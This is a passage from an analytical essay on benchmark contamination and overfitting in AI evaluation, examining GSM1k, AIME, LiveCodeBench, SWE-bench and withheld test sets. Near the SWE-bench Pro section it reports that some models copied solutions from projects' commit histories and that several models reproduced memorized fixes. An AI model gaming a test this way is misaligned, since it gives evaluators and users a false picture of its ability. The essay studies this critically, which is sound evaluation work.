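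The best submissions showed faint signs of overfitting. Gaps larger than chance would normally produce were most common in the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected from overfitting. But these gaps were typically below one point, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions.

The size of the tests helps explain this. The public split in that competition had about 249,000 examples. In the earlier example, picking the best of 20 versions added about four points on a 500-question benchmark, but it would add only about 0.3 on 100,000 questions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting, while many benchmarks for language models have a few hundred. Kaggle contestants also never saw the test answers, so the study measures only overfitting through repeated scoring. A language model, however, may have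 trained on the questions and answers themselves.

The study doesn't examine changes in rank, because chance can reorder contestants whose scores are almost equal. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a change in rank in a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, scores them against the private leaderboards because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit to the public ones.

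Rank changes are hard to interpret when the private part of a test set is small. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search systems, the leading system on 5,793 public queries could be expected to rank third or fourth on 45 private ones. With so few private queries, chance alone can cause this drop.

A leaderboard can limit overfitting by giving contestants less information. In Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), the leaderboard updates a contestant's score only when a new submission clearly beats their previous best, so contestants get no guidance from small, lucky gains. When Blum and Hardt applied this rule to 1,785 real Kaggle submissions, the rankings were very close to Kaggle's own. They suggest that researchers already follow a similar rule informally, and Recht's team mentions this as one possible reason why years of tuning did so little harm on ImageNet.

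### New word problems

Language models were scoring near the top of GSM8K, which made it an obvious candidate for a rebuild. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made at Scale AI, a company that produces training data.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. This and a final quality review reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, since language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

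The researchers compared the new problems with GSM8K in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two old models that GSM8K could not have influenced, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets.

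When the team tested more recent models, the largest drops were about 8 points. The results differed by family:

- Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems.
- Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent.
- GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

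Chance moves a single model's gap by about two points, so a three-point drop in one model is weak evidence of a benchmark-specific gain. Drops in nearly every version from one developer are much harder to attribute to chance.

Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. The two studies calculated their gaps differently, but a 6-point drop suggests that most of Phi-2's 36-point excess in the ConStat comparison with MathQA came from differences between the two benchmarks.

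To find out whether memorization caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test, since models usually assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36 and there were exceptions. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model that its developers had trained further on mathematics, had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and had almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. So some contamination did not visibly inflate scores, and some models probably gained from data resembling the test questions or from selection by benchmark score.

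The small drops among leading models may mean that their developers kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or that the models were strong enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination. If they are right, a small drop shows that a model's score is about right for problems of this kind, but not that its developer kept the test questions out of the training data.

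Like the parallel form in the 1991 school study, GSM1k copies the style of the original, so the score drops on it don't include any gain from practising that style. The Arena and multiple-choice experiments suggest that learning a test's style can raise scores by much more than 8 points.

### Four tests for a rebuilt set

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, proposed a stricter standard for the match. They call a rebuilt set a retro-holdout if four tests all fail to tell it apart from the original, at the conventional 5% level:

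1. **Difficulty.** Models from before the original's release score about the same on both sets.
2. **Meaning.** Software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the questions in the new set resemble one another about as much as those in the original do.
3. **Machine classification.** The researchers train a language model called BERT to tell the two sets apart, and it does no better than guessing on questions it has not seen.
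4. **Human judgement.** People who have seen labelled examples from both sets cannot pick out the new question from a group of three.

The researchers applied the method to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether models repeat common false beliefs. They rebuilt only the misconception questions that the benchmark's makers had not filtered. The makers had filtered the other questions by discarding any that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and nobody can repeat that step because that version is no longer available. Like the team behind GSM1k, the researchers did not use language models to write the new questions.

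The new set passed all four tests. BERT was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people picked the new question 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The researchers then tested 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Unlike on GSM1k, leading commercial models were among those with large gaps.

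Haimes and colleagues argue that any significant gap must come from exposure to the public questions, because the two sets are otherwise indistinguishable. The four tests don't quite support this, because a difference is easier to miss with less data and the estimates of difficulty were imprecise. For one of the three older models, the margin of error was 8 points either way, about the size of Mistral 7B's gap.

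The rebuilt set could also differ from the original in a way the four tests miss. TruthfulQA came first and could use well-known misconceptions, so a rebuilt set must use others. Recent models may have been trained on many more corrections of the famous misconceptions than of the others, whether or not their training data included TruthfulQA. Older models would do poorly on both sets, so the difficulty test might not detect this. The researchers acknowledge that old models are generally a weak check. They compare the problem to giving an elementary school pupil two mathematics exams whose later questions differ greatly in difficulty, since the pupil would get about the same score on both.

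They also applied their tests to 50 GSM1k problems, the only ones public at the time. BERT distinguished these from GSM8K problems slightly more often than chance, and the two sets also differed in how similar their questions were in meaning. GSM1k is therefore not a perfect match for GSM8K, but differences in wording don't necessarily make problems harder, and people had found the new problems about as easy as the old ones.

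Rebuilt sets are expensive and soon become less useful. GSM1k cost about $180,000. Zhang's team kept it private but promised to publish it by June 2025, and had to send the questions to AI companies' servers to test their models. The new TruthfulQA questions are public, and the researchers vouch for them only when testing models whose training data ends before 2024. New questions are cheaper to get from yearly contests or from language models, as in ConStat.

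### What stable rankings leave open

Haimes's team takes a drop in scores on a well-matched new test set as proof that developers gamed the benchmark. Recht's and Roelofs's teams instead emphasize that benchmarks remained useful, because models that scored better on the old test generally scored better on the new one.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The Kaggle study offers a partial answer, concluding that any overfitting that occurred did not change which submissions ranked among the top.

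Both readings can be right because they concern different uses of a score. Suppose three models can solve 50%, 60% and 70% of problems like those on a benchmark, and optimizing for the benchmark raises their scores by eight points each, to 58%, 68% and 78%. A customer who wants the best of the three will still choose correctly, but one who needs a model that solves at least 75% will buy one that solves 70%.

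Rankings are also less stable when models are close together. On ImageNet, the original scores ranged from 21% to 83%, while the drops differed by only about three points, so few models could change places. On GSM1k, the drops ranged from almost nothing to 8 points. Differences of that size would not reorder models 20 points apart, but they could easily reverse two models three points apart, as leading models often are. A high correlation between two rankings can hide such reversals, because most of it comes from the pairs that are far apart.

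Even perfectly stable rankings can't show that nobody optimized for the benchmark. If every developer gains the same amount by optimizing, the order stays the same and every score is too high. The order also stays the same if stronger developers optimize more. Models that would otherwise score 50%, 55% and 60% might gain 2, 6 and 10 points, for reported scores of 52%, 61% and 70%. The ranking is still correct, but the best model's lead over the weakest has grown from 10 points to 18. If the whole field optimizes more each year, scores will also overstate the rate of progress without changing any year's ranking.

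If all models had been optimized for a benchmark to the same degree, their scores would drop by similar amounts on a rebuilt test. A slightly harder test would produce the same pattern, and models that predate the benchmark are usually too weak to settle which is the cause. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would have missed a constant drop from overfitting. They suggested that detecting it would probably require new test data from exactly the same source as the old. The makers of a benchmark could provide this by collecting more questions than they need, splitting them at random and hiding one part for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

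## New questions and withheld questions from the same benchmark

Some benchmarks gain new questions without a rebuild. Mathematics competitions set new problems every year, and programming sites publish them all the time. Analysts can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training ended. Other benchmarks include withheld questions, so analysts can compare scores on the public and withheld parts.

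### Two years of one mathematics exam

AIME has 30 problems a year. When students sat the 2025 papers in February 2025, the 2024 problems had been online for a year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, has tested models on both years' problems. The table gives scores for six models and average scores for seven Chinese and twelve Western models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the 2024 score | Drop in log-odds |
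|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 84.7% | 61.0% | 23.7 | 28.0% | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 89.3% | 76.0% | 13.3 | 14.9% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 84.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 | 2.4% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 73.3% | 9.0 | 10.9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 15.0% | 6.0% | 9.0 | 60.0% | 1.02 |
| o3 | 90.3% | 88.3% | 2.0 | 2.2% | 0.21 |
| Average of 7 Chinese models | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.7 | 21% | 0.69 |
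| Average of 12 Western models | 67.5% | 63.1% | 4.5 | 10% | 0.32 |

The Chinese and Western models scored about the same on the 2024 problems, but the Western models scored seven points higher on the 2025 ones. The Chinese models lost 21% of their 2024 score on average, and the Western models lost about 10%. If the groups did not differ, a gap this large would still occur about 9% of the time (p = 0.09).

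That p-value depends on whether the drops are measured as relative losses or in percentage points. GPT-4o solved so few of the 2024 problems that its nine-point drop counts as a 60% loss, and without it the average Western loss would be 5.9%. A standard test on the percentage-point drops gives a p-value of about 0.01. Both calculations treat the models as independent, but the seven Chinese models come from only four developers, and two are versions of Kimi K2. Nationality is also a crude way to group developers, since Qwen3 lost less than most of the Western models.

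Human contestants did about 4% better in 2025 than in 2024, so a harder exam is an unlikely explanation. The 2025 problems could still have been harder for AI models. Models tend to be weak at combinatorics, for example, and nobody checked whether the 2025 exams contained more of it.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, searched the web and found that 8 of the 30 problems from 2025 had already appeared online in a similar form. They add that these were mostly easy problems and did not affect the overall results. Many of the 19 models, such as Grok 4, also came out months after the exam and could have been trained on it. Both facts would make the drops from 2024 to 2025 too small, so a drop of only two points does not show that a model's 2024 score was free of contamination.

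The difference between Chinese and Western models mostly disappears in other data. In scores collected by the GAIR research group, the Chinese models lost 19.4% and the Western ones 15.6%. In scores from Vals AI, a testing company, the losses were 11.2% and 10.8%. These datasets cover different and often weaker models, whose results are noisier. In the Artificial Analysis scores, the difference between the groups stays at about nine percentage points when only the strongest models are included. Still, the evidence that Chinese models' performance in particular carried over less is weak. In all three datasets, both groups did worse on an exam that people found slightly easier.

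### Using contestants as the yardstick

Balunovic and colleagues used human results more precisely. If the top 1% of contestants scored 80% one year and 84% the next, a model that scored 84% in the second year should have scored about 80% in the first. They drew a line through such pairs for contestants at many ranks and checked where each model fell relative to it. On AIME, many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than expected from their 2025 scores, and Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher.

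The researchers found a much smaller discrepancy when they repeated the comparison with HMMT, a university-run tournament for school students that is less prominent than AIME. This is the more informative result, because the same models were tested on both competitions in both years. If the AIME discrepancy had come from bad luck with the 2025 problems, or from recent problems being harder for models in general, HMMT should have shown a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that developers' training data was less likely to include HMMT.

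Each exam has only 30 problems, so scores are uncertain, and the published margins of error understate that uncertainty. The team ran every model four times on each problem and treated the four answers as independent. GPT-5's average of 91.25% over 130 problems therefore has a margin of 2.4 points. But a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again, and if all four answers always agreed, the margin would be twice as wide. Extra attempts help estimate how the model would do if it took the same exam again, but are much less useful for predicting its score on next year's exam.

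### Programming problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies the same idea month by month, using contest problems that programming sites have published since May 2023. GPT-4o did worse on problems from after November 2023, its official training cutoff. The scores of a DeepSeek coding model with 33 billion parameters dropped sharply on problems from after August 2023, just before the model's release. Its base version solved about 60% of the May problems from LeetCode, a practice site, but almost none of the September ones.

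The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on problems from other sites stayed fairly steady. A general loss of programming skill would have lowered scores on every site. LeetCode's problems might have become harder, but *Test of Time* (2025) provides some evidence against this. There, OpenAI's o4-mini reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the algorithm needed to solve them, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs on the rewritten versions. Harder algorithms would have stayed hard after the rewriting, so the models had probably been recognizing the original text.

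In the same experiment, models that had trained on the original problems showed no sign of it on the rewritten ones. Comparing scores by question date can therefore fail to detect training on a benchmark's source material if a language model rewrote the questions.

Comparing scores by question date can also wrongly suggest memorization. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession by a certain date. All the outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half. Models know most about the period just before their cutoff, and this knowledge gradually becomes outdated, so a model that memorized no answers can show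 the same decline as one that did.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from before and after the cutoff can't separate these explanations, however many questions an analyst collects. They instead look for a sudden change in the model's advantage over reference models at its own cutoff, because knowledge goes stale gradually, while memorization stops when the training data does. They applied this to 1,055 dated LiveCodeBench problems, using models whose training ended in 2025 as the reference. GPT-4o's advantage fell by 9.0 percentage points at October 2023, the cutoff they used for it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff, April 2024. Neither advantage changed significantly at five other dates. This is better evidence than the original drops, because a change in the difficulty of the problems would have affected the reference models as well.

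The researchers also tested the method on a known case by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's documents included the outcomes of past forecasting questions. That copy did better on questions from before the artificial cutoff than on later ones, by 0.053 on an error scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. The other copy's difference was 0.001. However, the leaked outcomes improved forecasts by only 0.024 on average. Most of them were "no", so the model also learned to lean towards "no", which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff. A drop at the cutoff can therefore exaggerate how inflated the earlier scores were.

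Zhang and Stadie tested four recent models on forecasting questions, and only GPT-5.5 showed a significant change at its own cutoff. The change was 0.078 relative to forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time, but 0.034 and not significant relative to other companies' models. The tests of the other three models could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

### SWE-bench Verified

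Software projects also produce dated questions, but the answers become public along with them. The original SWE-bench consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists how many came from each, including 850 from the web framework Django. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed. It became a standard part of model announcements.

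By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a model that fixes the problem correctly but picks another name fails.

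These faults make memorization easier to detect, because a model that remembers the original fix already knows the required names. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of the solutions would struggle to score much above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and correctly stated in its written reasoning that a later version of Django had added it.

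OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details they could only have learned in training. All three did so for some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of one fix from a short hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task description and its fix, including line numbers, from nothing but the task's ID.

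GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for hints and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The results are good evidence that the models had seen these fixes, but they don't show that any developer deliberately trained on the benchmark, since the same code is in the projects' public repositories and many developers train on public code. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not estimate how much this raised their scores. Its conclusion that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement is therefore stronger than its evidence. Others also regard the benchmark as unreliable, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

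### SWE-bench Pro becomes the target

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of memorization in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Other developers were also switching to it, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which added the benchmark to its public dashboard.

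The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which multiplied the odds of success by more than 13. Real progress must account for some of this, since models also improved on other programming tests, but by then developers had a strong incentive to practise on tasks of this kind. Mehta and colleagues' experiment suggests that such practice can help and that much of the benefit carries over. The public score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the rise came from practice.

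OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. Five software engineers also examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. The most common faults resemble those in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that require details missing from the task description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reports a lower figure of 15% to 24% unsolvable tasks.

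These figures make a score of 80.3% hard to explain. A model that solved all 531 tasks the agent review did not judge broken, plus the roughly 30 broken tasks whose tests accept incomplete work, would score 76.7%. The best model passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 that the review considered too strict, too vague or misleading. The engineers' count implies at least 36. The model may have worked out what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been wrong about some tasks. The model may also have known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes to the code), which requires no training on the benchmark.

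A new test is untargeted only for models whose developers finished work before it appeared. AIME 2025 was a fresh check on AIME 2024 in February 2025, but developers went on to report it in nearly half of that year's model announcements. For a model from late 2025, both exams are targeted measures, and a small gap between the scores may mean that the developer prepared equally well for both. The same would be true of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in mid-2026. Analysts need new questions for every generation of models, or questions that are withheld from developers.

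### Public and withheld parts of one benchmark

Some well-known benchmarks withhold part of their questions. ARC-AGI consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Its organizer, ARC Prize, publishes some puzzles and keeps others "semi-private", meaning that they are unpublished but must be sent to companies' servers to test commercial models. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI received many of the problems and their solutions, while Epoch held out the rest.

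Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro in three parts: 731 published tasks, 858 withheld for later checks and 276 taken from the private code of startups. The table gives results that the three organizations reported and the gap that chance alone would typically produce.

| Model and benchmark | Part open to the developer | Withheld part | Difference in points | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
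| o3, ARC-AGI-1, less computation (2024) | 82.8% of 400 | 75.7% of 100 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1, more computation (2024) | 91.5% of 400 | 87.5% of 100 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Pro, startup code (2025) | 23% of 731 | 15% of 276 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench Pro, startup code (2025) | 23% of 731 | 18% of 276 | 5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, hardest tier of FrontierMath (2026) | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | −32 | 13 |

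In two comparisons on ARC-AGI, o3 did slightly worse on the withheld puzzles than on the public ones, as it would if it had been overfitted to the public ones. But there were only 100 withheld puzzles, so neither gap is much larger than chance would produce. A small difference in difficulty between the two sets could also explain both gaps.

GPT-5's gap between the public and private parts of SWE-bench Pro is too large to attribute to chance. It isn't evidence of optimization, though, because Scale reported it when it introduced the benchmark, before anyone could have optimized for its tasks. The two parts come from different software projects, and the startups' code in the private part may be harder to work with. The public projects' code may also have been in the training data, which would help a model navigate it. The early gap is a useful baseline for judging later models, but OpenAI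 reports the rise to 80.3% only for the public part, so that figure doesn't show whether the gap has changed.

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it did not have, the opposite of the pattern that optimization would suggest. The withheld problems may have been easier, or the model may have been lucky. Other companies' models could serve as reference models, because their developers had access to neither set. Without their scores, we can't rule out that access raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the 28 problems.

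Withholding questions makes a benchmark less transparent. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify results on a private benchmark, and that its makers can give only some companies access, as happened with FrontierMath.

### Do private tests wear out more slowly?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. It concludes that benchmark makers should not rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence. The finding seems to suggest that withholding questions achieves little, and people have taken it to mean that private tests saturate as fast as public ones.

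By saturation, the researchers mean that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They measure it with an index between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−(gap / noise)²)

The gap is the difference between the highest and fifth-highest scores, and the noise is the difference expected from chance. If the top five models are almost tied, the index is close to 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

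The comparison covers 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones. If the index typically varies by about 0.3 from one benchmark to another, the average of four will vary by about 0.15 by chance. Private benchmarks would then need an index about 0.3 lower than public ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the difference to stand out. The study's claim to reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster is too strong for this amount of data. With so few private benchmarks, finding no difference is consistent with private tests having a large advantage or none at all.

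The study also took only one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it can show how tightly the top models cluster but not how long the clustering took. The average index was somewhat higher for older benchmarks, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The categories also depend heavily on how the noise is calculated. To prevent very large tests from dominating, the researchers calculated the noise as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions, so MATH-500's 500 questions count as about 22. Its top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%, and its index is 0.92, which the study classes as very high saturation. With all 500 questions, the index would be about 0.14, which the study classes as low. The researchers report that only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when they used the full number of questions, although the order of the benchmarks remained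 similar.

A tie among the best models is different from a benchmark-specific gain. As with rankings, optimization that raises every developer's score equally leaves the gap in the index formula unchanged. If one developer optimizes for the benchmark much more than the others, the scores spread out and the benchmark looks less saturated. A private test can saturate without any optimization when the leading models are about equally good. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, had one of the highest indices in the study, 0.99, with its top models at about 79%.

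The findings are therefore compatible with private questions being very effective against memorization, but they give some reason to doubt that secrecy alone will keep a benchmark useful for choosing among the top few models. The study also found that larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, but it makes practical sense too, because chance affects the results of larger tests less.

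## Benchmarks that developers report against benchmarks they do not

Only a few benchmarks have withheld questions, but outsiders can run dozens of public ones that developers rarely or never mention. If developers optimize for the benchmarks in their announcements, their models should look stronger on those than on the others.

### What developers advertise

Baack and colleagues published their record of the 2025 release announcements as a dataset called Benchmarking-Cultures-25. They ranked the benchmarks by combining how many developers and how many releases featured each one, so that a company with many releases would not dominate the list. The table shows eight of the top 15, with separate ranks for closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

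| Benchmark | What it tests | Overall rank | Rank, closed models | Rank, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 7 | 4 | 7 |
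| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| HMMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 15 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers classify 10 of the top 15 as testing mathematics at least in part. This slightly overstates the emphasis on mathematics, because the ten include GPQA Diamond, whose questions are all about chemistry, physics and biology. The ranks also differ a lot between developers of open-weight and closed models. LiveCodeBench was the most popular benchmark for open-weight models but 14th for closed ones, so a test can be a major target for one company and of little interest to another.

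An untargeted measure can quickly become a targeted one. Balunovic and colleagues had used HMMT as the less prominent counterpart to AIME, but HMMT appeared in 16.0% of the 2025 announcements.

Developers also wrote some of the tests they advertise. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI alone featured ten of its own.

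### Whether reporting is a sign of targeting

Developers have a reason to raise scores they plan to publish. Competitors' announcements also seem to influence which benchmarks they report, perhaps more than a benchmark's quality does. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after FutureHouse's report. A developer that feels obliged to report a test with known errors probably also feels some pressure to do well on it.

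But developers may also report a benchmark because the model happened to do well on it. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally difficult benchmarks, on which its model averages 70%, and the model's real strengths typically shift its log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 from one benchmark to the next. If the developer publishes the ten best results, the model will average about 77% on the reported benchmarks and 61% on the others. This 16-point gap appears even though nobody optimized for any of the benchmarks. An outsider who reruns all 20 will find the same gap, because the strengths are real.

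Conversely, a developer may have optimized for a benchmark that it never reports. It may have trained for that benchmark and still scored badly, or it may have trained on tasks that resemble several benchmarks at once. The data-selection experiments that targeted some benchmarks also improved others, which suggests that the second possibility is common.

The classification also depends on which documents researchers search. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias or safety in any of the announcements. Yet *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists BBQ, a test of social bias, among the benchmarks used in the August 2025 release of GPT-5. The likely reason is that developers put such results in model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out. A score deep in a technical document still gives developers some incentive to target the benchmark, though probably less than one in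 a launch table.

Researchers also have to decide how many release reports must cite a benchmark for it to count as reported. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmark tables from five developers' release reports and kept only the benchmarks that at least two reports cited. A rule like that would exclude 146 of the 231 benchmarks in Benchmarking-Cultures-25, because only one developer used each of them. A looser rule would keep them all, including tests that most developers may have ignored.

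### The test by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind

In an appendix to their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues used a very loose rule, counting a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it in a blog post, paper or video. The eight were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, a choice the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. Of the 41 benchmarks they classified, 26 met the rule.

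They then used their item response model to estimate each AI model's ability twice, once from reported benchmarks and once from unreported ones. If developers had optimized for the reported benchmarks, the first estimate should be higher.

The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and therefore harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported ones. The release dates in the study identify them:

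- **Programming and command-line work:** SWE-bench Verified, Aider polyglot and Terminal-Bench.
- **Mathematics:** FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the competition.
- **Other subjects:** Cybench (cybersecurity), OSWorld (operating a computer), VideoMME (understanding video) and LiveBench (a mixture).

The researchers chose the ten unreported benchmarks with results for the most models as the other group. The candidates included tests of computer games, creative writing, computer-aided design and identifying the country shown in a picture.

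The two estimates of ability also needed a common scale, which the researchers normally set through a single benchmark, the anchor. But every benchmark is either reported or unreported, so no anchor belongs to both groups. Their solution was to add the anchor to the other group as well. With SWE-bench Verified as the anchor, for example, they estimated abilities from the nine reported benchmarks, and then from the ten unreported ones plus SWE-bench Verified. They did this with each benchmark in turn and averaged the results. (Nine and ten make 19 anchors, though the researchers write of 20.)

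On average, models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress. At their main estimate of 0.55 units a year for leading models, it is closer to a fifth of a year, or about two and a half months. A sixth would match the rate of 0.69 units a year that they estimate for the period since spring 2024. The conversion is rough in any case because the size of a unit depends on the anchor, although the researchers found that changing the anchor had little effect on their main estimates.

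Ho and colleagues ran a permutation test to find out whether chance could explain the gap. For each anchor, they shuffled the other benchmarks into two random groups of equal size, added the anchor to both and calculated the gap again, 100 times in all. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so roughly one random grouping in five produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimizing for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

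### What the null result leaves open

With so few benchmarks, the test could detect only a large effect. If the random gaps follow a bell curve around zero, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that they typically vary by 0.10 to 0.15 units. The real gap would then have to reach about 0.20 to 0.25 units to be significant, which is four to six months of progress at the main rate. The ten most capable models in the study are within about 0.2 units of one another, so the test could have missed an advantage as large as the difference between first and tenth place.

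Adding benchmarks would not reveal gains that all developers share, because the fit would treat the reported benchmarks as easier than they are. Averaging also hides many differences between developers. If one developer in eight gained 0.8 units from targeting, equal to almost a year and a half of progress, and the others gained nothing, the average gap would be at most 0.1. It could be smaller because the fit has to match the anchor's scores in both groups, which pulls the two average abilities together. Estimating a separate gap for each developer, with the other developers' models as the reference, would better test whether any one company stands out.

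Ho and colleagues also gave each benchmark one label for all developers and dates. A test that only Mistral had reported would still count as optimized-for when they estimated the ability of OpenAI's models. This is a serious problem if the reporting habits in Baack and colleagues' dataset are typical, because most benchmarks there were reported by only one developer. The data also include models from 2023, which could not have been optimized for a benchmark that appeared in 2024 or 2025. Both errors mix untargeted scores into the reported group and make the gap smaller.

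Private test sets create a similar difficulty. The researchers used a private version of FrontierMath and counted it as optimized-for because developers report FrontierMath scores. Developers can practise for the style of a private test, but most cannot have trained on its questions, so this group includes a benchmark that is fairly well protected against memorization. It also includes LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions. Developers evidently still report benchmarks with such protection, since the published dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, lists both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 among the advertised benchmarks.

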